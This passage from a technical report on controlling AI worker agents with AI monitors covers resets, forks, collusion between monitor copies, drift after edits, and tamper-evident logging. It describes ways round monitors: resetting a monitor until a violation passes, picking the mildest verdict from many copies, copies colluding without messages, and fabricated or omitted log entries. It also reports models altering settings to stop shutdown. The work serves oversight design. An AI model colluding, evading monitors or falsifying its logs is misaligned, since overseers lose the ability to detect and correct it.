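Some resets are accidental. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its software to clear Claude's older reasoning when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. This should have happened once per return, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The company took 15 days to fix it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and because staff were using different builds from the public. Unlike the users of a forgetful assistant, the worker agents that a forgetful monitor checks have no reason to complain.

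Anyone who can reset a monitor can make it judge the same case again. If the monitor misses a given violation 20 per cent of the time by chance, the violation takes five attempts on average to get through. The harness can prevent this by storing every verdict outside the monitor and letting a flag stand even if a later run passes the case.

### How resets weaken favours and reputations

Resets also change what a monitor and a worker can gain from each other. In the earlier example of repeated dealing, reporting brought the monitor a one-time gain of 3 and ended favours worth 1 a round. Silence paid if δ, the weight on the next round, was at least 0.75. Now suppose that a reset wipes out the arrangement with probability r before each round. The next favour arrives only if the relationship continues and no reset intervenes, so its weight falls from δ to δ(1 − r). If each favour is worth v,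 all the future favours together are worth

vδ(1 − r) / (1 − δ(1 − r)).

With δ = 0.95 and r = 0.3, the weight is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, which is below 0.75. The favours are now worth about 2 instead of 19, so the monitor does better by reporting.

| Chance of a reset per round | Weight on the next round | Value of future favours | Better choice for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 19 | Silence |
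| 10 per cent | 0.855 | 5.9 | Silence |
| 20 per cent | 0.76 | 3.2 | Silence |
| 30 per cent | 0.665 | 2.0 | Reporting |
| 50 per cent | 0.475 | 0.9 | Reporting |

The break-even point is a reset chance of about 21 per cent. If the principal resets the worker and the monitor independently, and losing either memory ends the arrangement, a 12 per cent chance for each is enough, because 0.95 × 0.88² is about 0.74.

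The calculation assumes that the agents don't immediately start colluding again, although many of Cahyono's pairs did so while the scoring still rewarded it. It also assumes that agents do favours only for future gain, which *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) gives some reason to doubt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Gao and Raffo had language models play repeatedly against partners that changed between rounds and had no memory, so no partner could return a favour. People in comparable experiments cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, while several of the open-source models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time. Agents may therefore keep doing favours even when resets remove any future gain from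 them.

The same drop weakens good conduct that depends on memory. Suppose a worker gains 3 points by breaking a rule, but the monitor then checks it more closely, and the worker loses 1 point each round for as long as the monitor remembers. Without resets, the worker loses 19 points in all. With a 30 per cent chance of a reset, it loses about 2, so breaking the rule leaves it better off.

Records outside the monitor can undo this effect. If a restarted monitor begins by reading a list of the worker's past violations, the weight on the future returns to 0.95. But a record of past favours would also revive collusion, and agents will keep such records if they can. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents copied notes to their message board to save them from container resets. The principal should therefore decide what survives a reset. A case file with fixed fields for violations, warnings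 and open cases, and no free text, preserves the monitor's knowledge of a worker and leaves little room for a private understanding between them.

### Copies with different memories

Forking a monitor lets a company check more work at once and test an update on a spare copy. But the copies don't share what they learn after the fork. If four copies each alert a person at a worker's third violation, the worker can commit eight violations without an alert, two seen by each copy. A shared case file solves this problem too.

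Someone who controls what the copies read can do more harm by showing most of them a forged approval, so that the majority passes a violation as authorised. They can also run ten copies on the same record and submit only the mildest verdict. If each copy independently misses the violation 20 per cent of the time, at least one of the ten will pass it 89 per cent of the time. The principal therefore needs to know how many copies ran and what each one read.

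### Coordination without messages

Copies may also coordinate without communicating. Suppose two monitors have each let a violation through and each can report the other. If both stay silent, each gets 2 points. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. If both report, both get 0. Whatever the other does, a monitor gets one more point by reporting, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will report. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which reporting counts as defecting, and the principal wants both monitors to report.

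The prediction can fail if each monitor knows how the other works. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds on program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before it acts. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two monitors that follow this rule both stay silent and get 2 each. If one switches programs, the other reports it, and the one that switched gets at most 0. Neither gains by switching, so silence is an equilibrium. Two forks of one monitor start out identical, so they meet CliqueBot's condition.

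CliqueBot stops cooperating if the two programs differ by a single character, but other rules can tolerate such differences. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This looks circular, because each has to prove something that depends on the success of its own search, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they will find a proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that simulate each other instead. Each program has a small chance at every level of acting without simulating anything, which keeps the simulations from continuing forever.

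Real monitors don't prove theorems about each other's weights, but they may not need that much information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that, given a suitable measure of difference, two players who see only a single number for how much they differ can sustain every cooperative outcome they could with full access to each other's code. In its main example, cooperating gives the other player 3 points, and defecting gives the defector 1. Each player sets a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

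If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. A player that lowers its threshold to 0.9 defects 20 per cent of the time and gains 0.2 points on average from doing so. But the players are now less alike, so the other player defects 10 per cent of the time, and the first player loses 0.3 points as a result. Becoming slightly less cooperative therefore leaves a player worse off, even though the players meet only once and never exchange a message.

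Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information eight simple programs needed about each other before they colluded. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it gets the opponent's exact identity. At one level of caution and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed only 0.07 or 0.14, depending on the kind of information they received.

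Their paper also proves that transparency makes no difference if each player can always change what it does without changing what the other observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, in which both monitors report. A principal can move towards this condition by hiding each monitor's instructions and verdicts from the other. The principal may not need to hide everything, but the sudden jump from 0.47 to 0.48 suggests that a small leak could matter.

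### How language models treat their copies

Language models respond to information about similarity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the score rose, and cooperated every time once it reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

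Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100. These rates are rough because they come from only ten samples per decision. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players, which is somewhat reassuring for a company that uses a large panel of monitors.

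The models' written reasoning suggests that many cooperated out of self-interest. They expected a similar player to choose as they did, so cooperating seemed to bring about mutual cooperation. Kundu and colleagues formalize this using b, the probability that the other player will switch if this one does. In the game between the two monitors, a monitor that switches from silence to reporting gets 0 if the other switches too and 3 if it doesn't, for an average of 3(1 − b). Silence earns 2, so it is the better choice when b is above one third. For exact copies, b is 1, so they choose whichever action is best for them when they all take it.

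The principal can use this result to decide how to reward forked monitors. It should compare the payoffs when all copies report with those when all stay silent, as well as checking whether one copy gains by reporting alone. Suppose covert tests expose joint silence 30 per cent of the time, and each copy then loses 10 points. Silence is worth 2 − 3 = −1 on average and reporting is worth 0, so even copies that reason as one do better by reporting.

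Concealing from a monitor that it is dealing with its own copy may also help. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated. But models can try to infer who they are dealing with. When Kundu and colleagues let models read another model's reasoning, the models consistently judged it to be very similar to their own.

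Resets may not prevent this kind of coordination. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) analyses players who can watch simulations of their own game before they act, where each simulation may contain another. If p is the probability of a further simulation, the game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one in which p replaces the discount factor δ. The players respond to simulated play instead of remembered play, so wiping their memories would not remove the incentive to cooperate.

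### Running a copy as a test

Forking also lets the principal run a copy of the monitor on a case in a sandbox to see what the original would do, which is impossible with a human inspector. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies when this helps. In its example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000 if the assistant is honest, but Bobble takes everything if it isn't. Without a way to check, Alice keeps her money in the bank.

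If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, which can't tell that it is in a simulation, there is a new equilibrium. Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but Bobble would cheat only 1 per cent of the time. As in the inspection game, the cost of checking determines how often the other side misbehaves. The old equilibrium, in which Alice expects cheating and walks away, still exists, so cheap simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

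A worker that can run a copy of its monitor can learn in advance which actions the monitor will approve, and so gain an advantage over the principal. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation benefits only the side that runs it. Copies of a monitor, including retired versions, therefore need as much protection as the monitor in use.

### Edits that shift a monitor's judgement

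Companies edit monitors to correct faults and to cover new kinds of misconduct, but these edits can also unintentionally change how readily a monitor flags a case. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, isolated the effect of one routine edit, upgrading a model to its next version. They had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions.

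Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. If a monitor's suspicion scores followed a bell curve and it flagged every score above a fixed cut-off, a shift of that size would lower its detection rate from 80 per cent to about 71 per cent and its false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

The upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse, because the new version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. When the researchers picked the top 30 per cent, 59 per cent of the selection changed. The new version's written comments still addressed each proposal's particular faults, so a person who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. It could also still distinguish good code from bad, so a company can't rely on tests from a different task.

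The right fix depends on what has changed. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the company can move the cut-off. If the cases have changed order, the company has to score them again, because no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new ranking. If the scores have bunched together, it should not use the new version for that task. Zhang and Yang propose distinguishing these faults with about 200 calls on a set of unchanging cases before the new version judges anything important.

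Instructions are easier to edit than weights, since one person can add a line in minutes. In February 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added a line telling its chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nobody had approved it, according to Fortune (2025), and users discovered it because they could read Grok's instructions. Three months later, another unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI admitted that this edit had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Grok's odd answers revealed the change, but an edit telling a monitor to ignore one kind of evidence would be harder to notice, because the monitor would only raise fewer flags.

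Approved edits can go wrong as well. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude to be less wordy. The instruction, combined with other changes to Claude's instructions, made its coding worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. InfoQ reports that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality. Such small drops are hard to detect because, in a random sample of 200 violations, chance alone typically moves a monitor's detection rate of 80 per cent by about 3 points in either direction.

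A monitor's reliability depends on its memory and permissions as much as on its judgement. If its memory contains a false note that a worker has standing approval to switch off tests, the monitor may excuse every later time the worker does so. A monitor that loses access to a folder will find no violations there, even if its judgement is unchanged.

### Telling a changed monitor from better workers

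A company that rents its monitor may not learn about an edit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers offer access to fixed versions of a model but may still change the software, the hardware or the model itself. Its method tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to the words it produces, and can detect a change as small as one step of further training, but it works only with providers that disclose these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for ways to detect changes from outside with few queries. A company can use such methods to decide when to test its monitor again, but they don't show whether the monitor has become worse.

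If the number of flags falls, the workers may be behaving better or the monitor may have become more lenient. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tells these explanations apart by regularly giving an AI judge some old cases that people have already scored. The cases and the human scores stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

Li keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and tends to grow only if the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the chance that a single measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often someone checks it. An ordinary significance test loses this protection when someone repeats it after every new case, and in Li's experiments it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1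 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, and never misclassified it as a change in the system that the judge was scoring.

Fixed cases don't detect every kind of decline. According to *PromptOps* (2026), a judge can drift from human standards without any edit, because the cases it receives have changed. A monitor may still handle the fixed cases well but miss newer tricks. Like covert tests, fixed cases stop working if the monitor can recognise them, so the company should keep them secret and regularly add new ones drawn from recent work.

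### Fingerprints, counters and outside memory

Behavioural tests can miss a change to the monitor, so a company also needs to check directly what it is running. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. The company can compute fingerprints of the monitor's weights, instructions and permissions, sign them, and have the harness check the files against them each time the monitor starts.

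This becomes harder when the monitor runs on someone else's computer. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) relies on processors with a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read or alter. To check the program inside it, someone sends a random challenge, and the hardware returns a cryptographic proof that includes the challenge and a fingerprint of the program's code. This procedure, called remote attestation, shows which program is running, but not whether its memory is current.

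The program loses its protected memory whenever it stops, so it has to save its state on an ordinary disk. Encryption keeps the server from reading or altering the saved state. But in a rollback attack, a dishonest server restarts the program with an older saved state that is otherwise genuine. In a forking attack, the server runs several instances of the program and connects different users to different ones. The program can't detect either attack on its own, because a restart after an attack looks the same to it as a restart after a crash.

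A counter that only goes up can expose a rollback. Every time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new number with the state. If the counter is at 58 when the program restarts but the saved state is numbered 41, the state is out of date. Brandenburger and colleagues list several drawbacks. If the server crashes after the counter has gone up but before the save is complete, the program will wrongly report an attack. Each increase can take several milliseconds, which is slow for a busy service. The counter also belongs to one machine, so moving the program to another requires outside help.

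Their alternative relies on the memory of the program's users, which they call clients:

1. A client sends a request along with the number and fingerprint it received after its previous request.
2. The program compares these with its own record for that client, and stops if they differ.
3. If they match, the program carries out the request, raises the number by one, and computes a new fingerprint from the old one, the request, the number and the client's identity.
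4. The client receives the result, the new number and fingerprint, and the number of the latest request that a majority of clients are known to have seen.

If a client has a record of request 58 and the program has gone back to 41, step 2 exposes the rollback. After a fork, the two instances process different requests, so their fingerprints diverge, and a client that moves from one instance to the other exposes the fork. If the server keeps the groups of clients apart, those cut off from the majority can detect that the last number in step 4 has stopped rising. In tests on a data store running in protected hardware, the store kept 72 to 98 per cent of its speed when using the method.

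For an AI monitor, the clients could be the harnesses that send it cases. Workers can't be clients, because the method assumes that all clients are honest. The protected area in 2017 hardware held only 128 megabytes, far less than a large language model needs, but the company could use it for a small program that keeps the monitor's case file. The method would stop this program even after a reset that the company had ordered, so the company needs a separate procedure for approving such resets.

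### Who may change a monitor

A fingerprint check is useful only if the right people approved the version it matches. After the second Grok incident, xAI promised further checks on edits and began publishing Grok's instructions, according to VentureBeat. Publishing instructions suits a public chatbot better than a monitor, because the agents being monitored could learn what the monitor ignores. A company can show a monitor's instructions to outside auditors instead. It can also make its approval rule hard to bypass by setting the harness to start a monitor only if two of three named people have signed its fingerprint.

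The people who sign off on a new version need evidence that it works. Anthropic's plans after its faulty updates include broader tests for every change to the instructions, gradual release, and having staff use the same builds as the public. For a monitor, gradual release could mean running the old and new versions on the same records for a week while a person reads the cases where they disagree. This would reveal a shift towards leniency even in kinds of misconduct that the fixed test cases leave out.

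No worker should be able to change its own monitor, even indirectly. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes altered system settings to stop a shutdown, so a company can't rely on a worker not to use such access. Few companies would let a coding agent edit its monitor's instructions, but they can easily overlook indirect routes. The agent might maintain the script that installs the monitor's updates, write examples used to train the monitor, or add files to the folder from which the monitor loads its notes. An agent that can crash the monitor's server may also be able to trigger a reset.

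The company can find these routes by listing its agents, programs and files, and drawing an arrow from each one to everything it can change. The rule holds if no chain of arrows leads from a worker to its monitor. A company whose coding agents maintain all of its software, including the monitoring software, breaks the rule by default. It can fix this by having people or a separate group of agents maintain the monitors' code.

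The rule also limits what monitors may do to one another. If each guard in Hurwicz's circle of three could edit the one it watches, the first could edit the third to make it rewrite the second, which monitors the first. Guards in a circle should therefore only report on one another and leave all changes to the principal.

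## Logs that the agents cannot rewrite

Most of the remedies so far rely on a record of some kind. A log has to have four properties to support them:

- Its entries are true.
- It is complete, so everything relevant has an entry.
- It is tamper-evident, so nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed.
- Somebody reads it.

Cryptography provides tamper evidence very cheaply but does little for the other three properties.

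### Hash chains

The fingerprints that identify a monitor's files, called hashes, can also protect a log, because there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the log keeper computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ)

Here eₖ is entry number k, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. In the next table, someone has changed the second of four entries to "Worker runs test 12". The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

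| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker opens the test file | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | Worker switches off test 12 | 9b07 | e35a |
| 3 | Worker submits the change | 21fd | 70c8 |
| 4 | Monitor approves the change | d862 | 1b94 |

If the forger leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recomputes them will find that entry 2 hashes to e35a, but the log has 9b07. If the forger corrects that hash too, entry 3's hash no longer matches. But if the forger recomputes the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4, the whole chain matches again. The forgery can then be detected only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original, d862, kept where the forger can't reach it. Without that copy, the forger could also delete entry 4 without causing a mismatch.

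*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, lets operators copy the latest hash from its log to outside storage that only accepts additions. The log's hash chain covers hashes of the entries' contents, so a company can erase personal data from old entries and still verify the chain. Who controls the outside storage also matters, because if a company keeps both the log and the evidence within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the company (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026).

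### Merkle trees

A reader who wants to check an early entry against the last hash of a chain has to work through all the later entries. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. The log keeper hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head hash.

Suppose a reader has the tree head of a four-entry log and wants to check entry 3. The log keeper supplies two hashes as proof: the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The reader hashes entry 3, combines it with the hash of entry 4, combines the result with the hash of the first pair, and checks whether the final hash matches the tree head. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes,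 or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such trees to agents' actions, cites a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach require a log keeper to prove on demand that a given entry is still in the log and that today's log is consistent with what a reader saw earlier. The second proof is much better than random checks at catching small edits. If someone alters 10 entries out of a million, an auditor who checks 1,000 entries at random has only a 1 per cent chance of finding one. But if the auditor kept yesterday's tree head, a hash that summarises the whole log, they can ask for proof that today's log extends yesterday's, and the log keeper will be unable to give it.

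### Forward security

A log keeper can use a secret key to authenticate its entries, but an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key as well. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed replacing the key after every entry:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same secret key, A₀.
2. The logging machine uses its current key, Aⱼ, to compute a code that authenticates entry j.
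3. It then computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key A₅₀₁. They can compute every later key from it but no earlier ones, because nobody has a practical way to reverse the hash function. They therefore can't forge the first 500 entries, a property called forward security. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check the whole log.

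The intruder can delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey stress that no method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the compromised machine writes. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, which requires hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a printer.

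They also say that their method is unnecessary if the logging machine has a fast, reliable and secure connection to the trusted one, because it can then send each entry immediately. A company's agents usually run in data centres with such connections. Forward security is still useful there for entries waiting to be sent. It is also useful for agents on laptops or customers' machines that are often offline.

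### Witnesses and split views

A dishonest log keeper can keep two logs from the start and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. It might show the monitor a log in which a person approved a risky command, and show the principal a log in which the worker never ran the command. Neither log has been altered, and each is a valid chain with its own last hash, so neither reader can detect the deception alone.

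*Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) describes a design that makes such a lie hard to sustain. If a server hides even one change from one user, that user and the author of the change can never again see each other's changes, and they will easily notice this if they communicate at all. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, built a file system with this property that ran at a speed comparable to that of an ordinary network file system.

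Any log built on Merkle trees is at risk of split views, in which its operator shows different versions to different readers. One example is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Readers may not compare their copies, so some systems give the job to a witness, a separate party that keeps or checks copies of the log. Under the *tlog-cosignature* specification, a witness signs a new tree head, a cryptographic summary of the log, only after verifying that it is consistent with the log's earlier state. Readers can then reject any tree head that too few witnesses have signed.

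Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Two conflicting tree heads need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could support a split view.

Witnesses don't judge the contents of a log. As transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains, a witness to a log of firmware (the software built into devices) can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. This narrow role is an advantage for a company with AI agents. A witness only compares hashes, which ordinary code can do, so it has no judgement that could become lenient. It also doesn't need to see the entries, so a customer or an outside auditor can act as a witness without learning the company's secrets.

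Schneier and Kelsey also described how machines can do this for one another by entering each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If a machine later rewrites its log, the log will no longer match the hashes that the other machines recorded.

### PeerReview

Witnesses that receive the full log can also check whether a machine behaved correctly. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for doing this in networks whose machines may belong to owners who don't trust one another:

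1. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives.
2. The sender attaches its latest hash, signed, to each message, and the receiver returns its own signed hash with the acknowledgement. Each now has proof of what the other has logged.
3. Machines forward these signed hashes to one another's witnesses, which request the log entries that connect them. A machine that keeps two versions of its log can't produce a single chain that fits all its signed hashes.
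4. Each witness replays the log. It starts a reference copy of the machine's program from a saved state, feeds it the recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.
5. If the outputs differ, the witness has evidence that any other machine can check. A machine that doesn't respond remains under suspicion until it does.

If a machine breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct machine, even indirectly, PeerReview eventually exposes the faulty machine or an accomplice, or leaves one of them under permanent suspicion. It never exposes a correct machine. In one test, three faulty machines in an email network falsely reported that a stored message did not exist. Without PeerReview they could have kept doing this indefinitely, but witnesses exposed them after their first false answer.

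PeerReview also improves on Hurwicz's circle of guards, which works only if the guards tell the truth. A witness can't get others to accept a false accusation, because they require evidence they can verify. A dishonest witness can still fail to report a fault, so PeerReview guarantees detection only if every faulty machine has at least one correct witness. Otherwise, it may miss faults, but it still makes no false accusations.

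The other assumptions are that messages eventually arrive, nobody can forge hashes or signatures, each machine has one fixed identity, and witnesses have a reference copy of its program. The program must also be deterministic, meaning the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs.

Even when all the assumptions hold, replay misses some faults. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log is consistent, so only another source, such as a nearby station, could reveal the error. Replay also misses behaviour that follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose. The faults it does detect are found only after they have affected a correct machine.

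The overhead depends on the number of witnesses. With two per machine, a file server's capacity fell to about a third, because each server had to replay the work of two others and do its own. In the email network, five witnesses per machine raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

The full guarantee is impractical for very large networks. If up to 100 of 1,000 machines may be faulty, each machine needs 100 witnesses to be sure that at least one is correct. With nine witnesses picked at random, the chance that all nine are faulty is about 0.1⁹, so the chance that any of the 1,000 machines has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email network could grow to about 130 machines with the full guarantee, and to more than 10,000 if its users accepted similarly small risks.

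Witnesses must also carry out their checks, and PeerReview does not handle networks with selfish machines well. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents an alternative designed for such networks.

### Replaying a language model

A language model is usually not deterministic, because it picks each word partly at random. PeerReview handles ordinary random numbers by recording the seed, the starting value from which a program generates them. A company that runs its own model can do the same, but the output may still vary, because a processor that handles many requests at once may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. One changed word can then alter everything that follows. A mismatch would no longer prove misconduct, so witnesses might accuse innocent workers.

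Haeberlen and colleagues let designers choose which parts of a system to replay, so a company can leave the model out. If the company logs the model's replies as inputs, like messages from outside, witnesses can replay the harness, which is ordinary code. Replay would expose a harness that ran a command the model hadn't requested, or that skipped a required check by the monitor. It would not show whether the model should have requested the commands it did.

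Even a perfect replay wouldn't show whether a worker behaved well, because the reference copy is the same model. If the model tends to switch off tests that its code would fail, the copy will do so too and the outputs will match. Replay can reveal that someone has swapped the model or altered its output, but judging the model's conduct still requires a monitor. PeerReview's logs remain useful to that monitor, since Haeberlen and colleagues designed them to work with other kinds of check, such as a court's inspection of records from an electronic voting system.

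### False and missing entries

Even a perfect chain preserves false entries along with true ones. If a worker switches off a test and logs that all tests passed, the false entry still gets a correct hash, and the witnesses sign the tree head that covers it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding harness that kept a hash chain over its own record. They made the harness leave one of the model's replies out of the record in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

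Records can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. In one set of tests, the records of 19 of its 28 runs were missing replies, for this reason and one other. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

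Even careful readers miss many altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered versions. The best AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 and 10 per cent respectively.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no reader can certify that a worker agent's own log is complete from the log alone. Suppose a worker sends two emails with permission and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without permission and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both cases, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result. If the check confirms that every email had permission in the first case, it also wrongly confirms this in the second. Hash chains and signatures don't help, because they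 are the same in both cases too.

An independent record can reveal possible gaps in an agent's log. Zhao describes an invented firm whose agent's signed log lists three emails and passes verification, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The firm claims that a person approves every email the agent sends. One email that the agent is known to have sent without permission would disprove this claim, but confirming it requires evidence about every email. The fourth email neither proves nor disproves the claim, because a person might have sent it from the same account. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

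### Where to record

The recorder should therefore be outside the worker's machine, at a point the worker can't avoid. A worker has to call its model, and it needs a tool or network to affect anything else. Dai and colleagues recorded both the traffic with the model and the processes and file changes in the sandbox, and blocked every other route to the outside. They then compared this outside record with the harness's own, treating anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or alteration.

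In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A model with access to the rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past the original check. After a one-line repair, the check caught all 50 fabrications the model attempted in the second round. These experiments covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

One experiment showed why it helps to record in two places. The researchers made a harness report failed tests as passed, both in its own log and to the model, so the log of model traffic also contained the false results. But the process log contained each failing test's exit code, which exposed all 11 false reports.

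Different recorders see different events, and each has gaps:

| Event | Recorder outside the worker's machine | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies | Model provider, or a gateway in front of the model | What the worker did next |
| The worker runs a command | The system that runs the sandbox | Whether the worker had permission |
| The worker sends an email | Mail gateway | Messages sent by another route |
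| A person grants permission | The server that issues permissions | Whether the person understood the request |

In the hypothetical company with the coding agent, the server that stores the code is a good place to keep a log, because it receives every change regardless of what the agent writes in its own log.

The company itself could still rewrite a record it controls. A company that rents its model can compare the record with the provider's copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 model calls from one provider, and all matched their own record exactly. A developer that runs its own model has no such outside copy, so it has a greater need for independent witnesses.

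### Who may read the log

A log helps oversight only if someone reads it, such as a principal who uses it to correct a worker or replace a monitor. Letting workers read it can do harm, because they could learn what the monitors overlook, which monitor reported them, and which past cases were covert tests. In the bribery game, showing the players everyone's payments and fines often made matters worse. If workers can also write freely to the log, they can use it as a message board, as OpenAI's agents did with a shared internal service in July 2026.

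Different readers therefore need access to different parts of the log. Monitors need to see the workers' actions, but seeing one another's verdicts could make their mistakes less independent or help them coordinate. Workers may need their own past entries to resume a task after a reset or to challenge a false accusation. Schneier and Kelsey's design can enforce these limits because it encrypts each entry with a separate key that depends on the entry's type. The trusted machine can give a monitor the keys to commands and messages but not to verdicts or planted cases. The monitor can then read the commands and messages but can't change them undetected.

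The principal doesn't have to read the whole log. Software can check its hashes and compare it with outside records, and people can look at the mismatches. A monitor still has to check the entries for misconduct, and if misconduct is rare, the monitor's false alarms will take up most of the reviewers' time.

### Legal duties and draft standards

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and AI in some regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help identify risks and let providers and users monitor the system in operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the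 people who verified the results.

This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. It cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Providers will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of the act.

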